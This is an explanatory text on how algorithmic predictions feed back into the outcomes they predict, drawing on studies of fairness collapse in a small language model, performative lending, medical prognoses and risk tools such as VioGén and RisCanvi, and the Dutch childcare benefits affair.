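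Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, they had the model write biographies and then trained it on them. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, so about half of the text was its own. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written biographies as examples.

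The researchers then compared how accurately the model identified men's and women's professions from real biographies. The table gives the typical gap in accuracy between men and women across professions, in percentage points, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Round | Seeded: gender gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gender gap | Few-shot: MMLU |
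|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Some of the changes followed stereotypes closely. In the seeded version, the model recognised female nurses more often than male ones, and the difference grew from 9 to 43 percentage points. In the few-shot version, the overall gap returned almost to where it started, but this was not much of an improvement in fairness because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

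Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before standard measures show that a model is deteriorating. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while MMLU scores barely changed in the seeded version. Later rounds support it less well, because MMLU scores also fell substantially. They also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's own training data. A model can usually predict text it has generated easily, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model had not deteriorated.

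Another pair of experiments used each round's model only to write the next set of biographies, without carrying its other changes into the next round of training. General knowledge held up better, at 39.1% and 37.3% after five rounds. The gender gap still rose, to 17.9 points in the seeded version and 18.9 in the few-shot one. In the seeded version, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, so the bias seems to have levelled off rather than compounded.

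Larger models may respond differently, and developers can filter generated text before training on it. Nobody reviewed the biographies in these experiments, so the results also don't show whether human reviewers would have removed or approved the stereotypes.

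## When a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts

Even complete and correct records can mislead a developer if the model's predictions helped cause the outcomes. For example, a lender may charge a borrower a higher interest rate because a model predicts default, and the higher rate may then push the borrower into default.

Machine learning usually treats the source of the data as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the distribution of cases and outcomes depend on which model is in use. A developer fits a model to today's data and deploys it, the data change in response, and the developer has to fit another. This may go on until the developer reaches a stable point, a model that fits the data produced by its own use better than any other model would, so that retraining gives the same model.

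### A lender that doubles the risk

Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true risk:

default risk = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted risk

The lender trains its first model on loans made at the lowest rate, so the model predicts a default risk of 10%. The lender raises its interest rate accordingly, and 15% of the next borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next model predicts 17.5%, and 18.75% default. The prediction and the default rate both settle at 20%, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

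The model is now perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed rates. It predicts 20%, and 20% of borrowers default. An auditor who checked its accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the lender's use of the prediction has doubled the default rate.

Even a lender that cares only about prediction error could do better than this stable point. If a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, and error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, the error at the stable point is 0.16. If the lender instead predicted a 0% risk for everyone and charged them all the lowest rate, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. But retraining would immediately replace that model, because a prediction of 0% is too low for borrowers who default 10% of the time.

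Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. Such a model isn't necessarily good for the people it makes predictions about. For example, a lender whose interest rates drove nearly everyone into default could predict defaults very accurately.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if:

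ε < γ/β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε (epsilon) | Sensitivity: how far the data can shift for a given change in the model |
| γ (gamma) | Strong convexity: how sharply the training error curves upwards around the best-fitting model, which keeps that model from moving far when the data shift |
| β (beta) | Smoothness: how fast the slope of the training error can change when the model or the data change |

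Retraining settles at a stable point if people's outcomes do not react too strongly to the model and the model does not react too strongly to the data. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, β and γ are both 2 for squared error and ε is 0.5, so the distance at least halves each round. The predictions were 10, 5 and then 2.5 percentage points below the stable point. This is the earlier recurrence b(t+1) = g·b(t) + s, with g = 0.5 and s = 10 points.

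If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic might keep drivers off a road, while a forecast of light traffic might attract enough of them to block it. Each new model then predicts the opposite of the last one, and each is wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes such forecasts as self-negating. It also gives a more welcome example. An employment service offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment. If the training works, they find jobs sooner and the prediction looks too pessimistic.

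A single stable point also limits how long a prejudice can last. If the lender began by predicting a 40% risk for one group without good reason, its later predictions would be 30%, 25% and 22.5%, approaching the same 20% as for everyone else. But the feedback doubles any real difference. A group whose default rate at the lowest interest rate would be 12%, rather than 10%, ends up at 24% rather than 20%. A gap can also open between groups that would default equally often at the lowest rate. If one group has less money to spare, so that each point of predicted risk adds 0.6 points to its true risk rather than 0.5, its default rate settles at 25%.

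The 0.5 in this example is invented, and the theorem does not show how large the effect is for real lenders. Perdomo and colleagues ran a test on real credit records, but they simulated applicants' responses, such as changing how many credit lines they had open. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), another theoretical paper, cites studies from 2021, 2024 and 2025 for empirical examples. A lender could measure the effect on its own customers by randomly varying the interest rate among borrowers with the same predicted risk.

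### Prognoses that doctors help to fulfil

In medicine, a prediction can come true because doctors withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

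The table adds invented survival rates for 100 patients of each kind.

| Tumour | Before the model: treatment | Before the model: survival | With the model: treatment | With the model: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | Radiotherapy | 70% | Radiotherapy | 70% |
| Fast-growing | Radiotherapy | 40% | None | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. It rises because the difference in survival between the two kinds of patient has grown. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

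A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for these patients but only 20% now survive. Suppose the hospital then retrains the model. The new version correctly predicts 20%, and the hospital goes on withholding treatment. The predictions now pass both checks, so comparing them with outcomes no longer reveals the continuing harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a more general result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after its deployment, either it has not changed who gets treatment or it has changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that improves care should make its original predictions wrong. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, some of the predicted heart attacks will not happen. A hospital would then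 be making a mistake if it withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen.

These results come from proofs and simulations, without patient data. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Doctors do, however, use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance, which would not reveal the problem. They recommend comparing patients' outcomes with and without access to the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

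When doctors withdraw life support, it can be impossible to discover that their prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect him never to recover a tolerable quality of life, they and his family agree to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but his death would look the same in the records if the prognosis had been wrong.

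Such records can also keep a prognosis out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes patients from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO might improve enough over the years to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

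*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The model would then have less data to learn from, but some patients would still provide useful evidence, such as those doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Weighting cannot help if doctors always follow the model, just as it cannot help with districts that police never visit.

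### Groups that respond to low expectations

An interest rate affects borrowers whether or not they know about the prediction behind it. People may also change their behaviour because they expect others to judge them unfairly. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models this with two groups of workers, W and B, who are equally able to acquire skills. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers then decide whom to promote. Employers can see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has the skills.

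An invented example shows how this can trap one group. Promotion is worth £10,000 to any worker, and training costs are spread evenly across workers from nothing to £10,000. Of the trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of the untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses three times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it promotes people with unclear results only if at least 75% of them are trained.

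| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| What employers do after an unclear result | Promote | Reject |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | £8,000 | £4,000 |
| Share of workers who train | 80% | 40% |
| Trained share of those with unclear results | 92% | 67% |

Employers are right that fewer workers in group B have the skills, but only because they act on that belief. A model trained on their records would make the same correct prediction. Retraining corrected the lender's groundless prediction of 40%, but it would not close the gap between these groups, because this labour market has more than one stable point. The point each group reaches depends on what employers believed at the start.

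In this model, a single employer cannot break the pattern, even if it understands what is happening. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's new policy does not change their incentives. Many employers would have to change together, or the government would have to intervene.

Coate and Loury asked whether a rule requiring equal promotion rates would work. If employers started promoting B workers with unclear results, 80% of group B would train, and employers would no longer have a reason to treat the groups differently. But employers who still doubt group B can also meet the target by promoting B workers who fail the test. In the example, this is cheaper than promoting fewer W workers if group B makes up less than about 19% of the workforce.

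Training then makes little difference to a B worker's chances, so fewer B workers train. The share who train falls from 40% to 27%, then 22%, and settles at 20%. Employers now promote 84% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1, but the skill gap between the groups is larger than before the rule. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would end the stereotype more reliably than forcing employers to promote them.

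Their paper is entirely theoretical. It proves that a false belief about equally able groups can cause the outcome it predicts and persist under a promotion target, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In their model, the target is more likely to succeed when the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best conditions.

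### Users who leave

People whom a product serves badly can stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups start using a speech recogniser every month. It makes more mistakes with one group's accent, so 20% of that group's users leave each month, compared with 10% of the other group's. The groups settle at 5,000 and 10,000 users. If the developer retrains the model on recordings from current users, the better-served group supplies twice as much data. Minimising the average error then favours that group even more, and the gap can widen again.

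In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proved that this can happen even when the groups start with equal numbers and equal error rates. If improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and users are quick to leave, any small imbalance grows. In their simulation of two such groups, random fluctuations were enough to start the process, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In the urn model of police patrols, chance could also create a gap between two equal districts, but the feedback did not then widen it on average.

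As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues trained the model to do well on the cases with the largest errors instead of on the average case. This method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, does not require the developer to know which group anyone belongs to. It kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups in the simulation. They warn against relying on it for decisions such as loans or admissions, because the people for whom the model makes the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

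Hashimoto and colleagues also used the online platform Mechanical Turk to ask for 1,000 responses to autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Participants copied out tweets with the help of a system and said whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised the estimated share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other tweets. The researchers simulated the effects on user numbers over time instead of observing them. Participants also could not choose the dialect, so their answers may differ from those of people writing in their own.

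### When a fairness rule helps or harms later

An organisation might try to stop a gap from growing by imposing a fairness rule on its decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a rule can help or harm a disadvantaged group, depending on what happens to the people it newly selects. In the paper's model, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default.

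Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only if that chance is above 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit from loans that the bank has no immediate reason to make.

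In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score across all 100 |
|---|---|
| 30 (what the bank would choose) | +10.5 |
| 60 | +14.25 |
| 90 | +2.25 |
| 100 | −1.75 |

A rule that requires equal lending rates could raise this group's average score if the bank lends to 60% of another group, but at 90% it could leave this group worse off than if the bank had pursued profit alone. Liu and colleagues show that this danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then meets the rule mostly by lending more to that group rather than less to everyone else.

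They also studied a rule under which the bank must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) in each group. Neither rule is better in every case. This one is often more cautious, but it can also cause harm by encouraging too many loans. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's creditworthy applicants.

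The bank's errors strengthen the argument for a fairness rule. If it underestimates how many members of a group would repay, as a lender may when a few trial loans happen to default, it refuses people who would have benefited, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. To predict a rule's effect, the bank would need to know how repayment and default change people's prospects, but its past decisions may have prevented it from observing this.

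Liu and colleagues looked only one step ahead and assumed that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. They ran simulations on real American credit scores from 2003, but had to assume how loans would change those scores.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extended this model and found that a fairer policy can eventually cost the lender less as well, because lending to someone just below the break-even point costs almost nothing. If that borrower repays, they return as a more reliable customer. If they default, their score may fall far enough for the lender to refuse them next time. In simulations with credit scores for white and Black Americans, policies that gave fairness little or no weight left both the lender and the disadvantaged group worse off than some fairer policy did. This held when the lender counted only the profits and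 losses on loans it had made.

The result changes if the lender judges its policy by accuracy, treating wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as equally bad. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. Suppose it lends, the applicant defaults, and their chance of repaying next time drops to 20%. The lender can then refuse them and be wrong only 20% of the time. Its decisions are more accurate because the borrower's prospects are worse. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a lender's gains after introducing a fairer policy are not evidence that borrowers are better off.

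## How organisations turn AI outputs into routine

The engineering firm's model is designed only to give advice, so the recruiter can still interview an applicant who scored 58. But suppose the firm's software fills in "reject" for every score below 60, and the recruiter needs a manager's approval to change it. Suppose the firm has also cut the recruiter's hours to six, which is only enough time to read the CVs above the cutoff. The score would then decide most cases, even though the firm still describes it as advice.

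These arrangements belong to the firm and not to the model, so they stay in place when a developer supplies a better one.

| Routine | What changes for the recruiter | What remains after the firm replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Default entries and cutoffs | Rejecting takes no effort, but interviewing does | The pre-filled "reject" and the line at 60 |
| Reasons or approval for overrides | Disagreement takes time and attracts a manager's attention | The form and the manager's signature |
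| Performance targets | Departures from the score count against the recruiter | The target, which now applies to the new scores |
| Reduced staffing | Nobody has time to read CVs below the cutoff | The six-hour budget |
| Scores copied into other files | Another department sees "58" but not the CV | The old scores in those files |
| Vendor contracts | The firm cannot inspect or adjust how the software calculates scores | The contract, if the same vendor supplies the new model |
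| Loss of skill | The recruiter gets out of practice at judging CVs alone | The lack of practice |

An approval procedure can limit how often a recruiter overrides a model, regardless of how many mistakes the recruiter notices. If each override takes 15 minutes and the recruiter has one spare hour for every 300 applications, the recruiter can override the model on at most four of them, or 1.3%. That limit is the same whether the model makes five serious errors or 50. A low override rate might therefore reflect the recruiter's spare time rather than the model's accuracy.

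### Two systems that officials rarely override

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Spain's interior ministry sets the rules in its protocol *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025). An officer fills in a form about the case, and the software assigns a low, medium, high or extreme risk. Each level has its own protection measures, which police must apply at once. Officers may raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture, but they may not lower it.

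The risk level also determines how soon police look at the case again. If nothing new happens, they reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, medium-risk cases within 30 days and low-risk cases within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court has imposed protective measures. A mistaken low rating can therefore last much longer than a mistaken extreme one.

Officers accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, according to New York Times reporting in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so the many reports of 95% may not be independent measurements.

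Even an accurate figure of 95% would not show that officers rely on the system too much. Officers can only raise a score, so a score they think is too high is recorded as accepted. If an officer judges 100 cases carefully and thinks that 80 scores are right, 15 are too high and five are too low, the records will show 95% acceptance, although the officer disagreed with a fifth of the scores.

Accepting the score is also usually a safe choice. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) re-examined results from an earlier version of VioGén for 407 women. Of the 211 women in the lowest category, three reported new violence within three months, compared with 17 of the 196 in the higher categories. An officer who accepted every lowest rating would have been right about 208 women, and would probably have struggled to pick out the other three. These figures cover only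 violence that women reported, and police protection may have prevented some attacks.

Those rare errors can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. About 85% of women with active cases in November 2024 had ratings in this range. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of being killed, and the same share had applied throughout, about 83 of the 98 women would have had such ratings. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years, but it suggests that the ratings help to identify women in danger.

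Evidence of over-reliance would be stronger if officers' decisions changed for reasons unrelated to a woman's safety. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported that officers raised the risk level in only 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database. Eticas acknowledged that its sample was not representative. Ministry sources dismissed the audit because it used only 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million assessments, according to an elDiario.es article reproduced in the same database. The ministry had refused to let Eticas examine its data.

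People can also do harm by changing a score. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman at low risk and officers moved her down a category without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court found the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. The rule that officers may only raise a score prevents this kind of error.

Catalonia's prisons have a similar system, RisCanvi, which estimates risks including reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm. About 100 staff members act as "validators", who decide whether the algorithm's risk level fits what their colleagues have recorded about a prisoner. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, told AlgorithmWatch that validators agreed with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). He said the result guided decisions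 but did not dictate them.

Since the validators see the algorithm's result, their agreement does not show what they would have decided alone. But following the algorithm may improve their decisions. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's support. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient than prison officials. If it is more lenient, more overrides could mean fewer prisoners get parole.

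### Scores that other offices treat as fact

A score can gain authority when it moves to an office that did not produce it. VioGén generates a report on each initial assessment, with the officer's answers and the risk level. Police include this report in the file they send to the judge and prosecutor. Under the 2025 protocol, they send the results of later routine reassessments only if the risk has gone up. The court's file can therefore still show a level that the police have since lowered.

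Courts, prisons, prosecutors, forensic institutes, victims' offices and social services can all see VioGén's results, according to Martínez Garay. Units of Madrid's regional government joined the system under an agreement in May 2026 (BOE, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad*, 2026). Sharing the scores can help these offices protect a woman without making her repeat her story, but most of them see only the result of an interview they did not attend.

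The answers on the form may look more objective than they are. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item required a judgement that their prejudices could affect. For example, an officer has to decide whether a man is excessively jealous, or whether a woman was forced into sex that she did not openly refuse. Officers who hear the same account could give different answers, but staff in another office see only a yes or a no.

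Some evidence suggests that VioGén protects women born outside Spain less well, although Martínez Garay stresses that the available data are too incomplete for a firm conclusion. Martínez, García and colleagues found that foreign-born women were overrepresented among women killed by partners or former partners after an earlier complaint. The cause could be the score, the answers that police entered or what happened afterwards. If the score is too low for these women, the mandatory measures tied to it give them less protection, unless an officer notices the error and raises the risk level.

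Warnings about a score's limits may not reach everyone who uses it. RisCanvi is good at identifying prisoners who pose little risk but much worse at identifying dangerous ones. AlgorithmWatch cites an outside researcher who calculated from official data that more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Martínez Garay believes the tool's managers understand this and accept that a high score should not automatically lead to harsher conditions. In court, however, prosecutors give great weight to medium and high scores without considering these limitations.

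Prisoners also have difficulty challenging the score. Judges consider that the prison administration made the decision and the algorithm only informed it, so they do not treat the score itself as a decision that a prisoner can appeal.

Whether RisCanvi is biased against particular groups is disputed. An audit by the firm Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). Martínez Garay also found no harsher treatment of foreigners, but found unusually severe treatment of prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very poor backgrounds. The team warned that this severity could feed back into the tool.

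*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes a police risk score that has been part of courtroom practice in the Basque Country since 2010. Police include the results as evidence in every report that judges receive, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*.

Such a practice can last for decades. In 1993, Spain's justice ministry commissioned a ten-factor formula for deciding on temporary releases from prison, after a prisoner who had absconded on one took part in a triple murder. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that prison staff still used the formula 32 years later. In 2024 alone, more than 200 provincial court decisions cited it as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release. Replacing the formula would not change the scores or the reasoning in those decisions.

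### Targets, staffing and contracts

A performance target can make a prediction binding even if no rule requires staff to follow it. In November 2023 the medical news outlet STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated how long each patient would need to stay in a rehabilitation facility. According to STAT, managers first set staff a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, then tightened it to 1%, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days.

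UnitedHealth replied that it used the tool to guide care planning, not to decide coverage, and that its coverage decisions followed the criteria of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Patients' families sued the company that month. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

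If staff did work to such a target, their records would also overstate the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose a patient needs 26 days but the algorithm predicts 20, and staff end the stay after 20. The records will show that the prediction was exactly right. A new model trained on such records will also predict 20 days for similar patients, and managers can then apply the same target to its predictions.

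Organisations may drop checks when they lack experienced staff. In the UK, the tax authority HMRC wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because travel or other government data falsely suggested that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that, according to the National Audit Office, HMRC dropped a check against payroll records because it had too few experienced staff. HMRC was matching data and not using a model that learned from them, but even with a better model, somebody would still have had to check whether each family had left the country.

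Developers face similar pressures. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, and they described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. The sample is small, and the interviews do not show how often such pressure leads to a biased system.

A contract can also limit what an organisation can change. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that organisations often adopt systems after someone else has made many of the important choices, and may discover the effects only once they use them. For example, the engineering firm might sign a five-year contract for software that gives every applicant a single score. If the recruiters later want separate scores for skills and experience, the firm may have to pay for a new product or wait for the contract to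 end.

A system can also last without a contract. A group of academics and prison workers created RisCanvi for the Catalan administration without any private company, and it is still in use after about 15 years.

### Interpreters and lost skills

Some organisations assign staff to explain an algorithm's output to everyone else. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed the introduction of a crime-prediction algorithm in the Dutch police for 31 months. Intelligence officers had to present its predictions to police managers, but neither group could see how the algorithm had arrived at them. At first the intelligence officers simply passed the predictions on. Later they added their own explanations, and eventually they chose which predictions to present and replaced some with their own judgements.

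This could correct a biased prediction if the intelligence officers know the area well, but it could also add their own bias. Either way, the managers may believe they are following the algorithm when they are following a colleague's judgment. A new algorithm would not necessarily change this, because the managers would still need someone to explain it.

Other staff may lose the ability to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

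| Period | AI during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the centres introduced AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After the centres introduced AI, the doctors' detection rate when working without it was six percentage points lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less attentive or less practised because they were used to the AI's help. If that is right, better software would not restore their skill, and they would miss more growths when working without it.

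Critics point out that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the original rate without it, which is hard to explain by a loss of skill alone unless the AI was of little help. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. To separate these explanations, researchers would need data from the same months at comparable centres that had not introduced AI.

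A biased system can also become harder to abandon when staff lose the skills it replaced. If the engineering firm's recruiters have not judged a full set of CVs for five years, managers may reasonably doubt that switching off the model would make hiring fairer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Several of these routines were involved when the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Many fell into severe debt. An algorithm was only one part of the affair, although people often blame the whole affair on its bias.

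From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its staff should check. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, officials who checked the high-risk applications received no explanation of why the model had selected them.

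The tax authority's interpretation of the law, not the model, determined how much parents had to repay. Under that interpretation, which the country's highest administrative court upheld for years, a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a small mistake. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill could lead to a demand for tens of thousands of euros. If officials also decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused the parent an affordable repayment plan.

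The model did not select every family. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency, because investigators suspected the agency of fraud. Many of those parents had a migrant background. The authority kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 possible fraudsters, and other parts of the government could consult some of its information. People often did not know they were on the list and had no way to clear their names.

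This hypothetical example shows the model's effect separately from that of the repayment rule. Suppose 10,000 parents have Dutch nationality and 10,000 do not. In each group, 10% have made a €500 mistake in a yearly benefit of €10,000. The biased model selects 2% of the Dutch parents and 6% of the others for a check, and officials find every mistake in the cases they check.

| Model and repayment rule | Dutch parents who must repay | Other parents who must repay | Total demanded |
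|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, repay the whole benefit | 20 | 60 | €800,000 |
| Fair model (4% of each group), repay the whole benefit | 40 | 40 | €800,000 |
| Biased model, repay only the mistake | 20 | 60 | €40,000 |

Both the model and the law's repayment rule needed to change. Fixing only the model would have removed the difference between the groups, but 80 families would still have faced the same ruinous demands. A fair repayment rule would have reduced those demands by 95%, but without a fair model, parents without Dutch nationality would still have been three times as likely to receive one.

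The harm continued long after people inside the government knew about it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had wronged the parents from the childminding agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same parents. The administrative court abandoned its strict interpretation of the law in October 2019, and the tax authority stopped using the blacklist and the model in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

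Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensation, which is still unfinished. The ministry has completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government's progress report for the first half of 2026. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payments can claim more through a government website or a foundation that helps them tell their story. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027.

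It may miss that deadline. Four in five parents choose the foundation, which completes about 300 claims a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation started on their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that thousands of objections are still open and that the budget is approaching €12 billion.

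The compensation scheme has made large errors in the opposite direction. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer for help. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

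The law is also still changing, more than six years after the tax authority switched off the model. In October 2026 the government proposed clearer steps and deadlines for the help that municipalities give to affected parents, and equal conditions for parents who live abroad (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm that one affected parent's children suffered, according to parliamentary questions from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

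### When staff ignore the tool

Organisations cannot always make their staff follow an algorithm. In a 2017 study of American criminal courts and of newsrooms, the sociologist Angèle Christin found a wide gap between how managers expected staff to use algorithms and how staff used them. Some court staff ignored risk scores or criticised them openly. Others adjusted the information they entered until the software produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Their records would have shown perfect agreement with the algorithm, even though they had in effect overridden it.

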